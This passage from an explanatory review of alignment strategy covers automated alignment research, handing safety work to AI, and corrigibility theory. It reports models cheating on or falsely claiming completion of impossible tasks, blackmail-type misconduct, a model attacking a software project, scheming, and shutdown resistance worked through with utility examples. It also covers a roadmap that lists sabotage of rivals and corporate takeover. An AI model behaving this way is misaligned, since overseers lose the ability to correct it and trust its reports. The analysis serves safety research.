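He compares this to searching for pictures of baby peacocks and finding AI-generated chicks with fanned-out tails. Someone who has never seen a real chick has no reason to think the pictures are wrong. Seeing one would correct the mistake, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before having to align it.

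Wentworth thinks the obvious precautions can fail as well. An AI that has learned to please may argue that the team's favourite idea will work. If the team asks it to criticise its own proposal, it may find arguments that satisfy the team, which is much easier than finding a real solution. A test meant to separate real solutions from plausible filler may measure something else.

Wentworth lists these possible failures without estimating how likely each one is. The failures also seem to require a rather gullible team. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two others, all at AISI, explains how careful reviewers could end up in the same position.

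Their argument is about *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on a weak model shows about a much stronger one. Another is combining many uncertain findings into an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation is scheming. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements of such work, the agents will make mistakes that people don't notice. A company could then receive a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

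Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but in most sciences they can correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. With a powerful AI system, people might discover their mistake only after putting it to use. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of AISI thinks this lack of safe trial and error could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research.

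Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. This seems the most serious problem, because more of the same training makes it worse. The remaining mistakes may also be unlike human ones, so that reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

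Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in many papers. Eventually the agents' arguments may use concepts that no human can understand.

Current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These figures count only the cases people caught, and nobody has a good estimate of how many mistakes get past reviewers.

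### Ten tests that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next generation of AI is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together.

An invented example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and they run ten tests. An honest model always passes, while a schemer passes each test half the time.

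1. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming falls from 20% to about 0.02%.
2. Now suppose that all ten tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that a schemer passes every test if it is. A schemer then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10%.
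3. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is therefore about 2.5%, a hundred times the first estimate.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| No tests | 20% |
| Ten passes, wrongly treated as independent | 0.02% |
| Ten passes with the shared assumption | 2.5% |
| Twenty passes with the shared assumption | 2.4% |
| Ten passes with the shared assumption, and one pass on a test that does not need it | 1.2% |

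Ten more tests that rely on the same assumption barely reduce the risk, while one test that doesn't rely on it halves the risk. AI agents make tests that share the assumption very easy to produce, so a company could easily collect hundreds of studies without becoming much safer.

The plan also repeats the assessment for every generation. If each of five generations had a 2.5% chance of scheming, the chance that at least one was scheming would be about 12%. In practice, people would not know that the assumption had a 10% chance of being false, and might not know that the tests relied on it too. Estimating these things is another task that is hard to supervise.

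### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the April study, makes the most direct case for the plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align superintelligence themselves. They can understand research at that level because it is their own field. If people could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, such a model could too.

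This is a much lower bar than Wentworth's, but perhaps higher than it looks. The researchers in *TASTE* also knew the field, yet they often disagreed about which proposals were good. The problem Bowkis and colleagues describe also begins at human level, since it comes from flaws in the human judgements that agents learn from.

Leike also points out that researchers can now measure progress in many parts of alignment, with scores such as PGR and with automated audits. In January he reported that misconduct of the blackmail type had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six months later, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's hacking exercise. This was a different kind of failure, and it appeared in long tasks that Anthropic's measurements had not covered well. In Leike's favour, people found the new failure and could study it, though that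 kind of correction works only as long as the failures are survivable.

In a comment on the essay, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis, objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. Leike agreed that this is a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to change the agents' instructions when they see a shared mistake.

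That answer doesn't cover the mistakes Pfau is worried about, which are the ones people can't see. Leike's essay also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch lucky results, which is useful because Fable 5.1 rarely repeated its experiments. But if the same model replicates the work with the same assumptions, the extra evidence is like the second ten tests in the table. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, though they learn from much of the same data.

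Leike acknowledges that the main gap is in hard, fuzzy tasks. His team made little progress on them in 2025 despite concentrating its oversight research there. He hopes these tasks take up only a small part of researchers' time, so that automating everything else would still make researchers far more productive. However, even a small set of tasks can decide the outcome if it includes judging whether a system is safe.

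Yueh-Han and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that fallible human judgement could not let mistakes through in their own experiments, because the results came from objective benchmarks. That holds for whether a score improved, but someone still had to decide that the benchmarks represented deception or flattery well enough. Yueh-Han and colleagues agree that scores are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. They add that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Failures that appear only after days of work would also take much longer to study, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

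The experiments are a strong reason to automate work on known, measurable failures now. On the early-risk view, that work is a good part of what needs doing. Wentworth expects superintelligence to fail in ways that nobody has a benchmark for, and no result so far shows that AI agents can do trustworthy research on those failures.

### What to prepare now

The most useful thing to build is a set of tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. An agent would receive a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point and continue from there, and graders would compare its conclusions with the original team's. Researchers could also test whether agents can forecast groups of related events, which requires the same skill as combining related evidence about safety. The April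 study shows why the answers need strong protection, and why a method that does well should then be tested on entirely new data.

Methods of checking research also need to be tested. In a proposed exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show how many and what kinds of deliberate errors escape review, as a share of those planted. Agents' accidental errors may be different, but a measured rate for planted ones would still be much better than a guess. Another idea is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to examine properly.

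Alignment is a young field, so it has few examples of excellent work to learn from and few experts to grade new work. Organisations can start gathering both. Baig and colleagues found that agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only confident judgements, so discussion is probably worth the effort. Laboratories could also save the failed attempts that researchers leave out of publications, which Wen and colleagues consider valuable training data for future agents.

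Compute is affordable at the scale of these experiments. At $22 an hour, one agent working all year would cost about $190,000, and a hundred about $19 million. Research on the largest models would cost far more, and only their developers can do much of it. Carlsmith thinks companies could fail just by not giving the work enough computing power, staff or time, so he would still want them to be able to slow capabilities research even if AI turns out to be good at alignment. A company could commit in advance to using a set share of its compute for alignment, and an auditor could check whether it did.

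A shortage of reviewers may limit this work before a shortage of compute does. If checking each attempt took an hour, one person would need 40 working weeks to check the 1,601 attempts in the August study. Five agents produced the attempts for each failure in at most two days. Plans to add agents should therefore include money to train and pay people who can judge their work.

A foundation can pay for graded tasks, contests with planted errors and experts' time, though it cannot buy access to a developer's largest experiments. These would remain useful whichever company's models do the research. Someone with the late-risk view should favour them over another project to improve scores on a known failure, even though better automated researchers may also speed up capabilities work.

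## Deciding when to hand safety work over to AI systems

As AI systems do more of the alignment research, a developer eventually has to decide whether to stop checking it. Handover goes further than automated research, because the systems would also make strategic decisions, such as when to build a more capable successor. A developer that hands over too early may put AI systems in charge that scheme against it or plan poorly. One that waits too long may be overtaken by a more careless rival, or end up running systems that people can no longer control.

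Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes scenarios of AI development, separates two kinds of handover in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People hand over trust when AI systems could seize power if they tried. They hand over decisions when the systems choose what happens in practice, even if a person still signs the orders. He compares this second kind to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict the kingdom's next war would study the vizier.

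### What the systems must be like

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research sets out conditions for a full handover. The systems must not be scheming. They must also have the ability and judgement to do good work on hard-to-supervise tasks, including aligning the next generation, gaining time and choosing a strategy, and they must apply both even where nobody can check. His target is for them to roughly match the best human safety researchers through the equivalent of decades of work.

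Those researchers disagree with one another, but Greenblatt thinks the judgement of either Rohin Shah or Nate Soares, who is far more pessimistic about alignment, would probably be good enough. AI systems would have enough labour to pursue several approaches at once, and experiments would settle many of the disputes. Worse judgement within this range might make the work five times slower. That estimate is plausible for disputes that experiments can settle, but some disputes are about whether a successor is safe to build, and a mistake there could end the project.

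Finally, the systems must make their successors wiser and more trustworthy than they are. If they do, the first systems can have some flaws, because each generation corrects some of them. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "basin of good deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, people could hand over other tasks but would have to keep deciding for themselves which new systems to trust.

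Greenblatt attributes much of the difficulty to scheming, but his essay focuses mostly on the other causes. In a comment on Kokotajlo's piece, he suggests that getting competence and real effort from AI systems on uncheckable tasks may be the larger obstacle in practice. Current models clearly fall short of the competence he wants, since they do little better than guessing when judging safety research proposals.

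### Why he prefers weaker systems

Greenblatt favors handing over to systems near the minimum capability needed, partly because stronger ones would be harder to control. Ideally, their quality of thought would be no better than that of top human experts. He also expects stronger systems to be more likely to scheme, harder to oversee, and more damaging if stolen or misused.

Greenblatt argues that handing over to stronger, faster systems may save little time, because even the weakest suitable systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so human preparation would take up most of the time. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handover, and the work afterwards would take them another 20 months. Systems that work 20 times as fast would finish four months after preparation begins. Systems that work 500 times as fast would finish after just over three months, but they would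 be much more dangerous. If the weaker systems turn out to be too slow, they can study whether to hand over to stronger ones.

He also worries that companies will postpone handover out of fear while they continue to build more capable models, which would be worse than either handing over or stopping.

Greenblatt's advice depends on the minimum capability needed for handover being fairly low. If handover requires a system that learns from scarce information as efficiently as the best human experts, that system could probably become vastly superhuman by applying the same skill to far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that handover doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility that it does makes handover look substantially less attractive.

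The minimum level of general capability needed for the handover also depends on the systems' weakest necessary skill. If they become excellent programmers long before they can judge conceptual research, they will have greatly accelerated AI development by the time they are ready to take over safety work. Improving their conceptual judgement early would allow an earlier handover, at a safer level of general capability, though it might also speed up AI development.

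### The 90% estimate

Greenblatt thinks that if the systems get a good start, they have a pretty high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The figure is tentative, and he cites no data for it. "A good start" assumes that the systems are not scheming and already meet most of his other conditions.

His reasons are mainly about speed. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working perhaps 50 times as fast as a person, so each would do about four years of work in a month. The systems could also gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to act. He also expects abundant labour to help safety work more than capabilities work, because safety work relies less on computing power.

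Whether a month's lead is enough depends on how much extra work it takes to keep each new generation of systems fit for its role, which is a form of Cotton-Barratt's safety tax. Suppose the systems need three days of capabilities work to reach a level at which they can stabilise the situation. If safety takes as much effort as capabilities, they finish in six days. If it takes ten times as much, they need 33 days, and a month's lead is too short. Greenblatt thinks the tax could range from almost nothing to ten times the capabilities effort or more. If Cotton-Barratt is right that the tax peaks just above human level, it would be highest soon after the systems take over safety work.

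### Four phases

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen turn this into a plan in the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026. The part described here is for a responsible developer that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and willing to give up several months of that lead for safety.

| Phase | When it begins | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
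| Preparation | already under way | develops methods using systems too weak to cause a catastrophe themselves |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes AI researchers' labour more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's early-2025 job | guards against possible schemers and gets as much useful safety work as it can from AI |
| Pause | AI has enough general capability for handover, if it were also aligned | stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead making the systems fit for handover |
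| After handover | AI takes over safety work and strategy | leaves AI to align successors and deal with rivals |

If Cotra's guess of a roughly tenfold speed-up is right, Anthropic is already in the second phase, but METR's assessment suggests that the threshold for the pause has not yet been reached.

To reach that threshold, AI must at least be able, after some narrow improvements, to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. Larsen estimates with 80% confidence that AI would by then be speeding up AI research by 5 to 100 times. Such a wide range makes the threshold hard to use as an alarm, so a developer would do better to test directly whether AI can do the research and safety work.

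The roadmap places the pause at the threshold because each month of safety work is worth more when better AI helps with it. But safety falls further behind as AI approaches the threshold. One of the roadmap's estimates assumes that if AI research labour speeds up 15-fold, safety research speeds up only about fivefold. If a developer went beyond the threshold without handing safety work over to AI, the gap would keep widening, and the developer could still use only as much safety research as people could understand.

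After handover, the systems could find a method of alignment that takes few extra resources and give it to every developer. If safe methods still take many, rivals in a race may refuse them. The systems would then have to stay ahead of these rivals, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. One method the roadmap lists for sabotage is a company taking over the world. Many people would regard that as a catastrophe even if the AI did what the company wanted, so a developer should decide before handover which methods to forbid.

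### Dividing a six-month lead

Time spent preparing the handover is no longer available to the systems afterwards. Suppose a developer reaches the threshold six months ahead of its nearest rival. Without further preparation, it has a 10% chance of a good start, meaning systems that meet Greenblatt's conditions. Each month of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. These figures are invented, as are the two versions of what happens next:

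1. In the optimistic version, one month in reserve gives systems with a good start a 90% chance of success, as Greenblatt guesses. Each further month cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor, so two months give 99%.
2. In the pessimistic version, one month gives 50% and two months give 75%.

In both versions, the developer fails if it has no reserve or a bad start.

| Preparation | Reserve | Good start | Success, optimistic | Success, pessimistic |
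|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1 month | 47% | 42% | 23% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 41% | 41% | 31% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 34% | 34% | 30% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 27% | 27% | 25% |

If Greenblatt's guess is right, five months of preparation is best, but keeping a second month in reserve is only about two percentage points worse. If the guess is wrong, keeping the second month is seven or eight points better. It also protects the developer if the rival is closer than it seemed, since an error of one month would leave the five-month plan with no reserve.

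Greenblatt suggests using some of the preparation time for a trial project a fifth as long as the time the systems will have after handover. If they will have two months, the trial would take 12 days, in which each copy, working at 50 times human speed, could do about 20 months' work. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is checking the result, because people might need many months, or even years, to assess a conceptual project of this size. A developer with a six-month lead would probably have to hand over before it had properly checked the trial.

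### When the threshold is the wrong place to pause

The plan relies on an assumption, not spelled out in the roadmap, that the risk of catastrophe before the threshold is low compared with the risk after it. Greenblatt accepts that AI could in principle take over before it can do all the safety work, but thinks this is unlikely.

If that risk is substantial, the developer should stop earlier. Suppose that a one-month pause before the threshold would halve the risk of a catastrophe before the developer gets there. That leaves four months for preparation instead of five, with one month still in reserve. On the optimistic figures, the chance of success for a developer that reaches the threshold falls from 42% to 37%. The early pause is worth taking if the risk of a catastrophe before the threshold would otherwise be above about 22%. If that risk is 30%, the pause raises the overall chance of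 success from about 30% to 31%, while if it is 2%, the pause lowers it from 41% to 37%. The case for stopping early is stronger if work done during the early pause also helps prepare the handover.

Greenblatt and Larsen think a developer in this position should probably accept some risk on the way to the threshold so that it has more time once there. They would change the timing in several cases. With an unusually long lead, the developer has time to pause both before the threshold and at it. If a rival is advancing mainly by stealing the developer's models and methods, the developer loses little by slowing down, because the rival slows down too. A developer with a method that reliably prevents scheming in stronger systems might instead continue past the threshold before handing over safety work.

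People who hold the early-risk view can still disagree about when to hand over safety work. If the systems that receive the handover seize power, that counts as an early-stage catastrophe, even though it happens after the threshold. Someone who expects most early-stage risk to come from such a takeover can therefore accept the roadmap's timing. The reason to stop earlier is a belief that weaker systems could already do irreversible harm.

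### The authors' warnings and other ways out

Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft. They say misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of following it, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. If the roadmap fails more than half the time, and a good start leads to success 90% of the time, a developer that follows it gets a good start less than 56% of the time. Most failures would then come from handing over to unsuitable systems or from a catastrophe before handover, so preparing for handover deserves more effort than planning what AI should do afterwards.

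They list several alternatives for a developer that doubts it can align its systems in time.

- The developer could stop advancing, let rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety, then give the results to whoever eventually hands over. This would also show governments that the company takes the danger seriously. Greenblatt and Larsen expect chief executives to resist. They warn that the usual excuse, that rivals would ignore the safety methods, may be self-serving.
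- People could use AI to develop whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. Emulated researchers could work at AI speed, and nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which is far longer than this developer's lead.
- A government could use AI that remains under human control to gain a military advantage, then use that advantage to obtain more time. This needs close government involvement and creates obvious dangers of its own.

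*AI 2040* itself recommends delaying superintelligence. The podcast summary for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves a cautious decade for alignment. The roadmap's hurried handover is for a world without such an agreement, so a funder should be wary of treating it as a reason to stop working to delay superintelligence.

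### Handover without a decision

This planning assumes that somebody will decide to hand the work over. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* doubts that anyone will ever make a choice that clearly feels like handing over trust. *Machine organizations* describes an "implicit handoff", in which a company uses its own model so widely, and in ways so hard for outsiders to follow, that the model takes over much of the company's work.

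Greenblatt and Larsen largely agree with this as a forecast. They expect companies to pass the important thresholds without stopping, until people are too slow to follow what is happening and AI is in charge by default. Kokotajlo expects leaders to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. For a time, AI systems might be able to seize power while people were still delaying the work that would make the situation safer.

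The objection is a good reason to doubt that companies will follow the roadmap, but the choice of timing still matters. A company can decide in advance what evidence it needs before AI may design a successor without human review, and who must approve that step. It can also record how often staff reject or substantially change an AI system's strategic advice. If staff almost never do either, and cannot explain the advice without asking the system, the company has probably already handed over its strategic decisions.

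Recognising the drift helps only if people can still take the decisions back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that well-aligned systems might return decisions to people, for instance after dealing with an urgent danger or if they conclude that the handover was a mistake. It therefore advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. A commenter adds that people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own, and their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost it. To prevent this, a company could have some teams keep planning and running safety projects from start to finish, even when AI would do them faster.

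## Choosing theoretical work aimed at superintelligence

People who hold the late-risk view favour theory because a superintelligence's first serious failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Confidence in a safety method then has to come from understanding why it works and what would make it fail.

This argument for theory applies even if today's methods might work. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) explains why he has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group whose work he regards as a backup in case those methods fail.

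ARC studies neural networks. Most older theory belongs to *agent foundations*, which is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, agency and reliable reasoning are. Its researchers intend their results to hold at any level of capability.

### Why an agent may resist being switched off

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether people could build a powerful AI with no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

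In their simplest model, an agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Let v be what the agent can achieve, by the measure of its own goal, if nobody presses the button. Let p be the probability that somebody does, and s the reward for then shutting down. The agent's first action affects both v and p, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

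E = (1 − p) × v + p × s

Suppose the agent has three options (the numbers are invented). It can just do its work, with v at 100 and p at 50%. It can divert some effort to making a button press less likely, which lowers v to 90 and p to 10%. Or it can provoke people into pressing the button, which lowers v to 90 and raises p to 90%.

| Reward for shutting down (s) | Do the work | Prevent a press | Provoke a press |
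|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **81** | 9 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

With no reward for shutting down, the agent protects itself from the button because it can't do its work once it is off. It doesn't fear death or want power. With a reward of 200, it tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved that whenever an agent has manipulative options like these, it will prefer to prevent shutdown if the reward is low enough and to cause it if the reward is high enough.

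In this example, any reward between 77.5 and 102.5 makes the agent leave the button alone. But if manipulation sets the agent back only 1 unit of its goal instead of 10, the safe range shrinks to 97.75 to 100.25. A more capable agent will probably find ways to manipulate people that set it back less. It may also find plans worth far more than 100, which its designers would have had to foresee when they set the reward.

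One proposed fix, *utility indifference*, sets s equal to v for every first action. The probability p then drops out of the equation, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones. The AI would not reduce its performance on its main task, even slightly, to make sure that the drones could land safely after a shutdown.

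The fix can also stop working when the agent learns something new. Suppose the designers set the reward at 50 because carrying on is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If the agent then learns that carrying on is worth 0, it will have an incentive to get somebody to press the button.

Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open", and each later proposal has had to assume or give up something. In the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that is unsure what a person wants lets that person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this assumes the agent already wants what the person wants. The agent may also prefer to disable the switch if it can get the same information another way before deciding whether to carry on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits this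 condition to the game's inventors.

Penalizing an AI for disobeying a shutdown command has limits too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary utility scale can make disobedience always impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would instead have to rank obedience above every other goal.

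The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they don't favour a longer run over a shorter one. Cullen and colleagues trained agents that came close to this in small grid worlds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent is equally likely to choose a short run or a long one, however much more good it could do in the long one. The usefulness lost for the sake of safety therefore has no upper limit, though a developer might accept this for an agent whose runs have a fixed length anyway.

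### Reasoning from inside the world

Soares and colleagues assume that an agent can work out what each of its options would lead to. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how an agent can do this when it is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. A real AI is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts as that world, and can change itself.

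Their best-known example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. It takes $5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more, and otherwise it takes $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5.
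2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about taking $10 counts as true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem, with □ standing for "it is provable that", states that □(□P → P) → □P. P is therefore provable.

The agent takes the $5, and thinking for longer doesn't help. Nobody plans to build this agent, but the example matters because a natural way to define "what would happen if I acted differently" fails once an agent can predict its own behaviour.

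A successful theory would give designers a definition that doesn't fail in this way. It would also show when an agent has good grounds to trust a successor too complex for it to model in full. Every plan for AI to align its own successors depends on this. An AI may also revise its picture of the world until the terms of its goal no longer refer to anything. Wentworth's work on *natural abstractions* is about whether very different minds would arrive at the same high-level concepts. If they would, a goal about people or trees could keep its meaning for a superintelligence.

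Research on embedded agency has so far mostly produced clearer statements of problems. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied variants of AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, which considers every computable environment. They formalized failures that people had long attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent and proved that these failures occur. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski, Garrabrant and Soares did their work on embedded agency, has since turned to policy.

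### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

An agent smaller than its world can't include an exact description of that world among its hypotheses, so ordinary Bayesian learning loses many of its guarantees. *Infra-Bayesianism*, part of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, is meant to restore some of them, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains.

In a simple version, the agent's belief is a *credal set* C, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. It chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

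maximise over π: min over P in C of E_P[U | π]

For example, a robot knows only that a bridge has between a 60% and 90% chance of holding. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −20 if it collapses, and staying put is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 7 if the chance is 90% but −2 if it is 60%, which is less than staying put, so the robot stays. A robot that assumed a single figure of 75% would expect to gain 2.5 and would cross. The full theory also attaches a numerical offset to each distribution.

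This kind of caution gives a guarantee without requiring an exact model of the world, as long as the truth lies somewhere in the set. But the set must not be too large, because a robot that treated every probability as possible would never cross a bridge.

According to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, the agenda's practical aim is to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Such a proof covers only the worlds its assumptions allow, a difficulty shared by other proposals for AI with proofs of safety. A proof that holds despite ignorance about the world would be worth much more than one that needs an accurate simulation of it.

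Kosoy announced two papers on the mathematics in 2025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reported working agents in finite settings. The related *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies whether a computer can do this kind of learning efficiently. This work is still very far from a language model. The effort is also tiny, and Kosoy's public request for a grant to hire a third researcher raised nothing.

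### Predicting behaviour from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from a practical problem. A developer may want to know that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses, but can't run billions of realistic tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

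ARC conjectures that algorithms can exploit structure like this in any network, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be the network's output on a random input, for example 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, an estimator G should satisfy

(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² × Var[M]

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the average squared error from that many random tests, so G has to do at least as well as testing. It must also be *mechanistic*, meaning roughly that it never assumes that behaviour nobody has examined resembles behaviour somebody has. That condition is aimed at a model that behaves well only when it expects a test.

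The explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network, since only the algorithm has to use it. If the plan succeeded, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe without waiting for one to occur.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for simple networks with random weights. Its algorithm carries a statistical summary of the activity from each layer to the next. For a network of width n and fixed depth, and a small enough target error ε, the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments on networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, it was sometimes more than 100 times better than sampling.

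Trained networks are much harder to explain, because training adds structure that the explanation has to capture. *Low probability estimation* reports that in tests on small language models, ARC's methods for examining a model's internals beat naive sampling but lost to the best methods that only ran the model. The team then moved to theory on random networks. In comments on his post, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

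*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), admits that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure. It calls continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet expressed this goal as a well-defined conjecture.

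Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses by the head of the programme, but they are consistent with each other. If success halved a 20% risk, a 10% chance of success would lower the expected risk by one percentage point, and his example claims only 0.4 points. He also thinks that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into fundamentally new methods.

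### Whether to leave theory to AI

As of late 2026, AI systems have proved major open theorems, some with computer-checked proofs. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) describes tools that write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Anyone with a precisely stated problem can now try to solve it with little effort. This makes a theorist's skill at proving things less valuable and their skill at choosing what to prove more valuable, because a safety theorem is only useful if its definitions capture safety.

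Researchers disagree on the definitions even for the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues and Thornley all require that an agent never try to get the button pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. *The Law of Stop* reports that Vincent Conitzer goes further and proposes an AI whose primary goal is to be switched off. An AI prover could work out which designs meet each definition, but it couldn't determine which definition would keep people alive.

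ARC's first attempt to state its principle had a loophole, because the explanation could include the answer and the estimator could copy it. Someone could have used this to prove the conjecture without revealing anything about neural networks. ARC closed the loophole by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, but "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

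Some mathematicians worry about losing direct experience of mathematical understanding, as Akshay Venkatesh said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). For AI safety, people may not need to follow every proof, since a computer can confirm that the conclusion follows, but they must understand what the theorem states and what it assumes about the AI.

AI may also learn to supply good definitions, in which case theoretical work people do now would save only a little time. But current models are poor at judging research that has no clear measure of success. Christiano expects that if existing methods fail, people will have months or years to find new ones, not decades. He expects immediate threats to take up most of their attention, and the conceptual work they get from AI may still be plausible-sounding filler. He would rather do some of the thinking beforehand,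 and notes that his 2016 description of transformative AI fits the systems of 2026 well. That is encouraging, but it is only one forecast, and he chose the example himself.

People can do theory now and also use AI for it. ARC, for example, is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. A sensible division of labor today is for people to focus on definitions and on deciding which conjectures matter, while AI attempts the proofs and looks for loopholes.

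### The case against theory

Errors in theory can go unnoticed for years, and a research group may work from a bad definition for a decade, whereas an experiment on a model can fail in an afternoon. *The Veto Variable* still describes the shutdown problem as unsolved in 2026, eleven years after Soares and colleagues posed it. Theorists can find errors sooner by choosing claims they can check on a computer, as ARC has done since 2025. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months.

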